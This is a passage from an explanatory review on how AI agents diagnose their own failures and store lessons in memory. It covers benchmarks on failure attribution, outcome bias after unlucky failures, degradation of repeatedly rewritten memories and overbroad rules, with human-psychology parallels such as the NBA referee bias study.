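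The observers did pay attention to evidence that the students had neglected. Of those who could see past finishing times, about 70% mentioned the student's history when they explained their thinking, compared with 2% of the students. They were also about four times as likely to mention possible obstacles. But the history was misleading here, because the students finished the tutorial much earlier than they said they usually finished assignments. A student who relied on it completely would have predicted a date that was far too late. An outsider may therefore be better at seeing that a past failure is relevant but still misjudge how much to change because of it.

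### The basketball referees

The most striking evidence that awareness reduces bias comes from professional basketball. Price and Wolfers had earlier found that NBA referees called more fouls on players of another race. In May 2007 the finding made the front page of the New York Times, and star players and the league's commissioner commented on it. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) compared the seasons before and after the publicity.

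They measured how many more fouls a player received per 48 minutes when all the referees were of another race than when all were of the player's own, allowing for differences between individual players and referees. In the original data, which covered the seasons starting in 1991 to 2002, the gap was 0.18 fouls, or about 4% of the average. It was 0.23 in the 2003 to 2006 seasons, after the original data ended but before the publicity, and almost exactly zero in the four seasons after the publicity.

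The bias had shown no sign of fading for at least 15 seasons, and then seemed to vanish just as the referees learned about it. This is surprising given the failed warnings, especially since referees make their calls in a fraction of a second.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages make it look. The estimated fall of 0.23 fouls is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.48 to a rise of about 0.02. The data after the publicity are also compatible with a remaining bias of up to about 0.17, close to the original figure. However, Pope and colleagues report that a separate test on yearly estimates did find a significant break in 2007. Referees also called about 6% fewer fouls overall in the later period, so something else about the game may have changed.

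If the bias did fall, it is still unclear why. Pope and colleagues looked for signs that the league had stepped in and found none. The referees who left were no more biased than those who stayed, and the new ones were no less biased. The share of mixed-race crews didn't rise after 2007. League officials said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed the referees' training or incentives. In their 2014 paper, Pope and colleagues therefore conclude that individual referees most likely changed how they made decisions once they knew about the bias.

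The 2018 published version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious. It lists changes by individual referees as one possible explanation, alongside adjustments by players and pressure from the institution. It also describes the result as a new kind of Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behavior because they know others are watching. If so, the cause was scrutiny, and a private warning with the same information might have had no effect.

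Several differences could explain why the referees changed when participants in other studies did not. The evidence was about the referees' own work, and *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) cites the view that people may not recognize their own fallibility until they are personally confronted with it. A referee could still have blamed colleagues, but only about 66 people officiated regularly, and the published numbers covered the whole group. The referees also had careers and reputations to protect and four seasons to change their habits, while Fischhoff's participants had little to lose and only one short session.

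The referee study is therefore weak evidence that awareness is enough by itself. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (2022), a review of attempts to reduce prejudice, lists as a common pitfall the assumption that people will lose their implicit stereotypes once they become aware of them. Teaching can still help. Writing on Springer Nature Communities about their 2025 review of more than 50 randomized trials, researchers reported that games teach people to avoid biases better than lectures do.

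Pope and colleagues leave open whether the referees would have changed if they had seen the same evidence in private. The private case is more relevant to agents, because an agent usually reads its lessons with no audience and no reputation at stake.

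## Does the agent find the real cause of its mistake?

An agent often fails to find the real cause of its mistake. In one of the most detailed tests, two language models read records of failed attempts and correctly explained fewer than 30% of them. An agent with a wrong explanation may change something that was working and leave the actual fault unfixed. Sometimes there is no fault to find, because the agent made a good decision and was unlucky.

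### What a bare failure reveals

Many agents learn only whether an attempt passed or failed. Suppose an agent made one serious mistake in an attempt of $n$ steps, and a mistake at any step would have been enough to cause the failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the mistake was at step $k$ is then

$$P(k \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid k)\,P(k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(\text{fail} \mid j)\,P(j)} = P(k)$$

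because $P(\text{fail} \mid j)$ is 1 for every step. Each step is exactly as suspect as it was before the agent heard the result. To narrow the search, the agent has to read the trajectory.

The real cause of a mistake is hard to find because a trajectory can have dozens or hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a single early decision may have caused the failure. In an example from *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a wrong decision at step 7 shows up only when software tests fail much later. A traditional program throws an error where it breaks, but an agent can carry on and deliver a wrong result.

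Language models are poor at finding the step that caused a failure. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 picked the correct step in only 2% to 4% of cases when they read the trajectory and answered directly. A method that separates root causes from their later symptoms raised this to 28% to 31%. *FALAT* (2026) describes a search that follows the dependencies between steps. The search found the decisive step in 46.0% of automatically generated trajectories and 29.1% of harder, hand-crafted ones.

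These scores probably make the models look worse than they are. People can reasonably disagree about which step was decisive, and an agent that blames step 12 when the answer key lists step 11 may still write a useful lesson.

### BenchTrace

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can explain a failure and whether a correct explanation helps an agent avoid repeating it. It uses 1,821 attempts, or episodes, at six kinds of task: text adventure games, household chores, grid navigation, science experiments, web shopping and group travel planning. Two other models marked the main failures in each episode, and a human expert settled their disagreements.

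Huang and colleagues then asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 three separate questions about each episode:

- **Detection:** Does the agent's performance have room for improvement?
- **Localization:** At which steps did the most important failures happen?
- **Diagnosis:** Given the correct steps, what kind of failure was it, and what went wrong?

| | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on detection | 95% | 94% |
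| Average overlap with the correct steps (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Correct kind of failure | 45% | 56% |
| Average score for the explanation (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The high detection scores are not impressive, because every episode in the collection contains a failure and a model that always answered "yes" would score even higher. Each model passed all three questions in sequence on fewer than 30% of episodes, and wrong diagnoses were the most common reason for failing.

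Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The answer key is also debatable, because the two annotating models often classified the same failure differently before the human expert intervened, especially in the adventure games and grid navigation.

To measure later behavior, Huang and colleagues introduced the failure avoidance rate, the share of test cases in which an agent avoids a kind of mistake it has met before. The agent first learns from a recorded episode that contains the failure. The software then places it in an episode just before the same kind of failure originally happened, and the agent continues from there. This guarantees that the agent has a chance to repeat the mistake, whereas in an ordinary before-and-after comparison it might never reach the same situation again.

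A program checks whether the agent avoided the failure. For operation failures, which are single-step errors, it looks for any later response from the environment that matches one from the original failure. For strategy failures, such as walking in circles, it looks for a similar stretch of responses. To test the program, a person and a Claude model each judged the same 180 cases. They agreed on 132, and the program's result matched theirs in 81.8% of those. The program would probably do worse on the 48 disputed cases.

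Agents also avoid many failures without having learned anything. With the six tasks weighted equally, an agent running on Qwen3-32B avoided 35% of failures without memory and 37% with Reflexion. The best method, EvoTest, which also rewrites the agent's instructions, reached 41%.

A correct diagnosis was associated with a larger difference. For operation failures, agents avoided a repeat in 48.5% of cases where the model had answered all three questions correctly and 37.3% of other cases. Finding the right steps was not enough, since agents avoided a repeat in 34.6% of cases where the model had found them and 39.6% of cases where it had not.

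The 34.6% figure covers 745 cases, and in 363 of those the model also had the right diagnosis. Taking these out shows how agents did when the model found the right steps but explained them wrongly:

$$\frac{0.346 \times 745 - 0.485 \times 363}{745 - 363} \approx 0.21$$

They avoided the failure only about 21% of the time, which is much worse than average. Huang and colleagues suggest that knowing where a failure happened doesn't help an agent without the right diagnosis, and may mislead it.

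The mix of tasks could also explain some of this. Without memory, the agent avoided 58% of failures in web shopping but only 15% in household chores. If the models more often found the right steps in tasks where failures are hard to avoid, the rate would be low even if wrong explanations did no harm. A failure that is easy to explain may also be easy to avoid. However, *HPFA* (2026) cites earlier work in which models corrected their reasoning better when told the cause of the error, so a correct diagnosis probably helps.

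Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents forget a lesson as they process other episodes. They published these results only for adventure games with Qwen3-32B. The table shows how often agents avoided the failure when they returned to the same episode.

| | No other episodes in between | 4 others | 9 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 23.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| Reflexion | 26.7% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
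| EvoTest | 48.1% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| ReMem | 37.0% | 35.7% | 36.4% |

They conclude that agents forget early lessons, but the evidence for this is weak. The agent without memory had no lesson to forget, and its rate also fell sharply, from 23.3% to 8.3%, so the cases in the last column may have been harder. The percentages also suggest that there were only about a dozen of these cases. If so, ReMem, which reorganizes its memories as it goes, may have avoided four failures, compared with one for the agent without memory.

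When the lesson came from a different game, all six memory methods scored fewer points than the agent without memory, at least when the agent had seen no other episodes in between. Yet five of the six avoided the target failure more often. AutoSkill, which saves lessons as skills, had the lowest score but the highest avoidance rate (46.2%, compared with 26.7% without memory). Huang and colleagues blame the low scores on lessons that are too specific, such as a list of which rooms to enter in one detective game.

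### Reflections that repeat a false account

An agent that retries a task may write the same wrong explanation each time. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for this in published logs of Reflexion running on GPT-3.5 in a simulated household. The agent had written at least one reflection on 50 of the 134 tasks. For each of these, they calculated a reflection repetition rate:

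$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\text{later reflections that nearly duplicate an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections after the first}}$$

Dixit and colleagues report that in 16 of the 50 tasks, at least half of the later reflections were near-duplicates, and none of the 121 reflections from those tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the software restated the real task at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, in which an agent stores a false account and keeps acting on it despite evidence against it.

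They then ran the 16 tasks again in several ways, with up to ten attempts at each.

| | Reflections naming the right object | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, memory erased before each attempt | none written | 2 of 16 |
| GPT-3.5, must quote the failed step | not reported | 2 of 16 |
| GPT-3.5, program extracts the errors | 86% | 3 of 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary reflection | 100% | 2 of 16 |

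With its memory erased, the agent solved two tasks on the first attempt. Those two tasks had seven and eight attempts in the original logs, so the old notes may well have hindered it. The agent failed the other 14 tasks even without notes.

A program searched the trajectory for actions that had no effect and actions the agent had repeated, then added them to the reflection prompt so that the agent didn't have to find these errors itself. The repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10 and most reflections now named the right object, but the agent solved only one more task than it did with no memory. The new prompt also restated the task, including the object's name, which could explain much of the improvement in naming. GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time and still solved only two tasks, so an agent can describe its task correctly without being able to complete it.

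The comparison with the original runs has a serious problem because the reported results for those runs conflict. The results table lists the original agent as solving 0 of the 16 tasks, which according to the text means none within ten attempts. But the same table gives the number of attempts needed to solve each task, which ranges from 2 to 14 and is ten or lower for 12 of the 16. These numbers add up to 121, the number of reflections, as one would expect if the agent wrote one reflection after each failure and stopped when it succeeded.

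If so, the original agent solved at least 12 of these tasks within ten attempts while using its supposedly false notes, whereas the agent with no memory solved two. The setup may have changed between the two sets of runs, so the difference doesn't prove that the notes helped. But it is hard to see how an agent could solve so many tasks while looking for the wrong object. Dixit and colleagues may have matched some logs to the wrong tasks, which would also explain why none of the 121 reflections named the right object.

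They also argue that agents get stuck less often when feedback is specific. By their measures, the agent got stuck on 32% of the household tasks that needed reflection and 82% of those on a simulated shopping site, where it learned only the outcome. The figure was 17% for programming problems, where a failed test shows which input gave the wrong answer. In the shopping logs, 56% of the reflections from stuck tasks described what had gone wrong without explaining why. For example, an agent might write that it had clicked the wrong item without working out which size, color or price requirement it had missed.

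This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that agents learn better from informative feedback. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and 17% is only 4 of 23 problems. When Dixit and colleagues extracted the failed test for the agent on those four problems, it solved two, the same number as before.

### Lessons from bad luck

Even an agent with a perfect record of what happened can draw the wrong lesson if it treats bad luck as a mistake. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 current models and 256 invented situations, or "worlds". In each world, an agent has a recurring task, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that can do it. A log lists the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

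The main test had three steps.

1. A model read a scripted run in which an agent chose the better tool because it was more reliable. The tool then failed because of a temporary error.
2. The model wrote a lesson, using a lightly adapted version of the instruction that ReasoningBank gives for failed attempts.
3. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson. It then chose which tool to call first in the next run.

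One more failure should hardly change the choice of tool. In a sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs, or 84.2%. Another failure would lower this to 202 of 241, or 83.8%, still well above the other tool's 60.4%.

Even so, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson from the failure, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki fixed the analysis in advance and collected about 90,000 answers across all conditions, so the average effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

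The models varied widely around the average. The table shows how often each one chose the worse tool after the chance failure, including under two rewritten instructions.

| Model | Irrelevant note | Original instruction | Added note on judging decisions | Single instruction for all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
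| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| **Average of all 11** | **0.4%** | **11.6%** | **7.5%** | **3.1%** |

The first rewrite added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand, which lowered the average to 7.5%. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and let the model answer that nothing needed to change. It lowered the average to 3.1%, but because it changed two things at once, it's unclear which helped. Neither rewrite helped Mistral Large 4 much.

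The rewrites might also have a downside that the experiment didn't test. In every world, the failure was temporary and the better tool remained better. If a tool had permanently broken, a model that didn't have to change anything might have missed a lesson it needed.

How much of the 11.6% counts as error depends on the world, because in half of the worlds the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. To isolate the lesson's effect, Nakayashiki calculated how much more a failure increased use of the worse tool when the model read a lesson than when it read an irrelevant note. The difference was 4.2 percentage points in worlds with the statement and 18.1 points in worlds without it. Without the statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken. But the lesson contained no evidence about this beyond what the model could already see, so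 it is odd that the lesson had such a large effect.

Some of the lessons were reasonable, but the models applied them at the wrong time. In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. On the next run, it started with the worse tool and cited this advice. In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 called a single failure "expected variance" and advised keeping the more reliable tool.

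The lesson affected which tool models chose only when they also read that the previous run had failed. When they read the same lesson after hearing that the run had succeeded, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki didn't test a note that only repeated that the run had failed, so some of the effect might come from reading about the failure twice rather than from the advice.

A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices. Models chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank's instruction for failures is to explain why the attempt failed and how to prevent it, which implies that the agent did something wrong. The instruction for successes doesn't imply this, and the log contains a clear reason to switch back to the better tool.

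People also confuse bad luck with bad decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor went ahead with heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and probably add five years to his life, but had an 8% risk of killing him. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

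Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count when rating a decision. Seven said they shouldn't, but those seven still gave higher ratings after good outcomes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had shown this bias. The original sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and again found that outcomes affected ratings.

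In later experiments, Baron and Hershey found the same bias in judgments about gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision maker had private information. But they note that outcomes are often useful evidence. If someone doesn't know how reliable a tool is, a failure should lower their estimate of its reliability. Agents at work seldom have logs of hundreds of comparable runs, so they have more reason to learn from a single failure than the models in Nakayashiki's experiment did.

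The parallel with agents is only partial. Baron and Hershey's participants judged other people's decisions and showed the bias for both good and bad luck, whereas Nakayashiki found a clear effect only for bad luck. But in both cases, the judge had enough information to assess the decision separately from its result, and the result still influenced the judgment.

### Plausible explanations of one's own behavior

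People are often mistaken about why they did something wrong, even when they know what went wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

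People can also credit the wrong cause. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Maier in which participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. Most people were stuck until Maier casually set a cord in motion, after which they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint when he pressed them to explain how they got the idea. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not.

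Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behavior by picking a cause that seems plausible rather than by recalling what happened in their minds. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague had participants read a job application and rate the applicant, then estimate how details such as her appearance or a spilled cup of coffee had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't read the application, guessed how such details would affect the ratings.

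The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both were right about what influenced ratings of intelligence, where the obvious factors did matter. For ratings of likability, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' explanations had little or no relation to the actual effects.

The claim that people lack access to their own reasoning is controversial. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and critics who reanalyzed the job application study found evidence that participants had some insight into their judgments. It is much safer to claim only that a confident and plausible explanation can be false.

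An agent that reflects on a finished attempt reads the trajectory, which doesn't contain the calculations inside the model that produced each action. If a command failed because of a misspelled file name, the agent can find the cause in the trajectory. If the agent ignored an instruction because other text in the context had a stronger influence, it can only guess why, and "I should have been more careful" will seem plausible whether or not it is true.

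## Does the lesson stay sound in storage and apply to the right cases?

An agent may write a correct lesson but later garble it while updating its notes, or apply it to a task that only looks similar. If a faulty version then influences what the agent does, the agent can relearn the fault from its own records, even after someone deletes the note. The evidence is strongest for damage from rewriting and weakest for faults that come back after deletion.

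### Repeated rewriting

Many memory systems have a language model update the stored lessons after every task. In the collapse that the inventors of Agentic Context Engineering reported, one such update erased nearly the whole document. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that lessons also get worse gradually. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind Agentic Context Engineering.)

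Their clearest experiment used puzzles modeled on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. The model sees pairs of colored grids and must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by recoloring every shape inside a frame. The researchers picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, so it had no failures to misdiagnose. It still solved all 19 puzzles when it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the solutions. But when it updated them after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%.

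Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved exaggerates this kind of drop, because some of the solutions were lucky. But there was no drop on the same puzzles when the model used the lessons written in one pass, so luck can't explain the whole drop. A larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs allows another check.

| | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
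| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The 33 puzzles were the ones GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, so the perfect score in the top row is guaranteed and the drop to 22 is partly due to selection. The comparison between one round and ten avoids this selection effect because the model used memory both times. Accuracy still fell by 17 points, about three times the typical variation between runs.

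Newer models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent freely inspect, revise and delete its own notes. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 scored 68%, compared with 78% without memory, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 18%, compared with 28%. GLM 5.2 had returned to its original 22%. Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher with memory, at 48% compared with 40%, but it had reached 58% earlier. Each model's peak is the best of several measurements, so the drop from that peak probably overstates the real decline.

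To find out which part of the update does the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do with its memory.

| How the agent updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the full records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

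Accuracy rose when the agent could no longer edit old lessons, and rose further when it couldn't see them while writing new ones, so errors in old lessons seem to spread into new ones. Deleting lessons helped, so lost text alone doesn't explain the harm. But even the best version that wrote lessons did worse than using the full records, which suggests that the agent loses something useful the first time it writes a lesson.

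In another experiment, agents could choose at each step whether to keep a solved puzzle whole, delete it or turn several into a lesson. They filled the space with whole puzzles and wrote few lessons. They were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons, and removing the option to write lessons did not lower their accuracy. When they had only the lessons, their accuracy fell to what it was without memory.

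These puzzles favor keeping everything because they come from only six families and each stored solution is a short, correct program that the model can adapt. Results on other tasks were more mixed. In the simulated household ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini solved 54% of tasks without memory, 85% with the best set of lessons and 92% with full records of expert attempts. But on AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with lessons (74%) than with full records (70%). Shinn and colleagues also found that a reflection helped more than the previous trajectory, but that trajectory came from a failed attempt, which is a poor example to copy.

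A lesson can also lose its effect without being rewritten. In BenchTrace, agents avoided fewer repeat failures after working through other episodes, though the evidence for this was weak.

### Rules that apply too widely

Rewriting a lesson tends to remove the conditions under which it holds. In ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues found that lessons about moving an object misled agents when they also had to clean it on the way. But many lessons are already too broad when first written.

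Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, measured this by having an agent write a free-form lesson after each task and then testing it on several groups of other tasks. For a lesson $u$ and a group of tasks $C$, they calculated

$$\Delta_C(u) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left[J(\Theta \oplus u,\, x) - J(\Theta,\, x)\right]$$

where $J(\Theta, x)$ is the agent's score on task $x$ and $\Theta \oplus u$ is the same agent with the lesson added to its memory. A good lesson should raise scores on tasks that need the same behavior. It shouldn't lower them on tasks that merely look similar, or on tasks the agent could already do.

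Many lessons raised scores on tasks like the original but lowered them on cases just outside those where the lessons applied. Broad lessons with no stated conditions did the most harm, and the harm grew as the agent saved more of them. Keeping only the lessons that had improved performance on the original task didn't prevent this. When Tang and colleagues later added a condition to the harmful lessons, many of them stopped doing harm and kept much of their benefit.

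One of their examples is a rule that told a calendar agent to edit the existing event instead of creating a new one whenever a request mentioned the word "reschedule". This is right for "reschedule my dentist appointment to Friday", and it would have prevented the duplicate appointment that Allard and colleagues' agent once left behind. But if a user writes, "We can't reschedule Tuesday's review, so add a second one on Friday," an agent that follows the rule moves Tuesday's review to Friday, and the user loses the Tuesday meeting.

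The original rule raised scores by 10.4 points on tasks where it should help, but it failed 3 of 16 tests designed to break it. The narrower version applies only when exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. It failed none of the 16 tests and raised scores by 7.6 points, about a quarter less than the original.

The calendar rule went through a procedure that tests every lesson before saving it. The agent has to state when the lesson applies, what to do, what should happen as a result and how to check it. By default, the software then tries the lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 designed to break it and 16 that the agent already solves. It saves the lesson only if three things hold:

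- Scores rise by at least 3 points where the lesson should help.
- The lesson fails no more than 5% of the tests designed to break it.
- Scores on tasks the agent already solves fall by no more than 1 point.

If a useful lesson fails in cases that a clearer condition could exclude, the agent gets one chance to narrow it.

In one run, the software saved 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that raised scores enough to pass but did too much damage elsewhere. On average, those 101 failed 23% of the tests designed to break them. A filter that checked only for improvement would have saved about as many bad lessons as good ones.

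With the full procedure, 3.6% of saved lessons later lowered scores on new tasks. That share rose to 10.6% without the tests designed to break lessons, and to 9.4% when a language model's opinion replaced the automatic checks. Removing those tests had a smaller effect on overall success. On WebArena, the agent solved 39.8% of tasks with the full procedure and 37.4% without them.

Passing is weaker evidence than it may seem. With 16 tests, a limit of 5% doesn't allow a single failure. But if the tests are typical of neighboring tasks, a lesson that goes wrong in 10% of them still passes with probability

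$$0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$$

The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because the agent needs results for 40 tasks with and without each proposed lesson. It works only where software can check the outcome, which rules out much of what agents do for people.

A rule can also depend on a condition that it doesn't state. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian et al., 2026), an IBM study of agent memory, describes a rule for collecting results that arrive in pages. The rule told the agent to keep requesting pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. This works if the agent knows the limit. In one task, the agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it took the first page of five items to be the last and missed the rest. It had solved the same task without the rule.

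When an agent draws the same lesson repeatedly, that shows the situation is common, but not that the lesson is right. This rule looked well supported because the agent had arrived at it in many separate tasks. Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the rule by hand so that the agent sets the page limit itself and continues until a page comes back empty, which removes the hidden condition.

### Faults that come back

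Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it. Suppose an agent has a rule to search the cabinets before using the microwave, although the microwave is in plain sight. It follows the rule, wastes several steps and eventually heats the food. Its records then contain a successful attempt that began with a search of the cabinets. If someone deletes the rule, the agent may well write it again when it later looks for patterns in its successes.

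Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. To address it, they store trajectories and results but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar past attempts and either reads them directly or writes temporary guidance from them, such as a plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. It chooses between these options based on what worked on similar tasks, and discards any guidance when the task ends.

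They compared this design with three others, which stored trajectories, lessons or both. They also ran established methods such as Reflexion and ExpeL. The tests covered three open models and three simulated environments: ALFWorld, the shopping site WebShop and the science laboratory ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then attempted new ones. The table shows three of the nine combinations and the average of all nine.

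| | ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | ScienceWorld, Gemma 4 | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 29.3% | 70.4% | 44.2% | 40.6% |
| ExpeL | 7.2% | 88.0% | 51.3% | 45.0% |
| Stored trajectories | 41.6% | 84.4% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Stored lessons | 42.7% | 84.7% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Both | 33.3% | 81.9% | 56.3% | 49.3% |
| Stored trajectories with temporary guidance | 54.7% | 96.0% | 54.1% | 59.9% |

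Temporary guidance gave the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. The two exceptions were with Gemma 4, where storing both trajectories and lessons did better on ScienceWorld, and Reflexion scored 98.0% on ALFWorld against 97.3% for temporary guidance. Each gap is about one task, so these are effectively ties.

The same method can help one model and hurt another. ExpeL raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate on ALFWorld by 18 points and lowered Llama-4-Scout's by 22. It's unclear why, but the extra text may have led Llama-4-Scout to stop almost immediately. When it had both trajectories and lessons on ScienceWorld, it averaged only 1.15 model calls per task and succeeded 7.2% of the time. An agent following a bad rule would normally take more steps. If the extra text did make the model stop early, the content of the lessons may hardly have mattered.

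The new design also differs from the others in how it chooses what to write, so the overall comparison doesn't show that discarding guidance is what helps. A more direct test changed only whether the agent kept the guidance for later tasks.

| | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
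| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding guidance was better every time, and by much more for the weaker model. This is good evidence that keeping guidance can do harm, but the harm could come from clutter or from reusing old advice where it doesn't fit, without the same error appearing again in a new lesson.

For each new lesson, Wang and colleagues traced which lessons the agent had been reading when it produced the underlying trajectories. They flagged a lesson as harmful if success was at least 5 points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it. In most of the six settings, lessons that descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern. An agent tends to retrieve the same family of lessons for a difficult kind of task, and all of them will look harmful because the agent often fails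 there. The researchers accept that the pattern doesn't establish a cause, so error reproduction remains a plausible but unproven mechanism.

They also tested how much a wrong lesson harms an agent that reads it. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong skills led it to complete about one task fewer than it did with none, so in this test correct skills helped far more than wrong ones hurt.

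Screening lessons before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons, an agent that relied on stored lessons improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on WebShop. But adding the screened lessons to the design with temporary guidance lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even lessons that pass a stronger model's screening can apparently hurt performance when the agent already has guidance better suited to the task.

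### How many lessons to give a model

The IBM study suggests that the right amount of memory depends on the model. An agent writes one to three lessons after each practice task. A language model then merges two lessons only if following one would amount to following the other, and keeps all others. Jayaram and colleagues tested the resulting collections on 168 AppWorld tasks, with each model using lessons it had written itself.

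| Model | No memory | All its lessons | Number of lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 207 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 191 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 199 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 improved steadily as it received more lessons. A 12-rule summary raised its score to only 82.7%, a gain less than a third as large as the one from the full set. Of its 191 lessons, 144 came from a single attempt each, and a summary tends to drop such lessons. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, scored higher with about 29 lessons selected for each task (55.4%) than with all 199 (51.2%).

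The evidence for giving strong models every lesson is better than the evidence for giving weak models fewer. In a later test, averaged over two runs, GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern as DeepSeek, scoring 87.8% without memory, 88.4% with 29 lessons and 93.2% with all 164. The advice for weak models depends mainly on gpt-oss-120b, where the selected and full sets differ by only seven tasks. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, and they picked the best of four setups using the test itself, which biases the result in favor of the chosen setup. Gemma-4-31B, the next weakest model, gained almost nothing from any amount of memory they tried.

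These large gains from stored lessons are compatible with the damage that Zhang and colleagues found, because the IBM agents wrote their lessons before the test and didn't keep revising them. A large collection of specific lessons can help a capable model, provided that the agent doesn't repeatedly rewrite it. But the full set increased DeepSeek's token use by 78% per task, while selecting lessons for gpt-oss-120b added only about 5%.

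### How people recognize that a lesson applies

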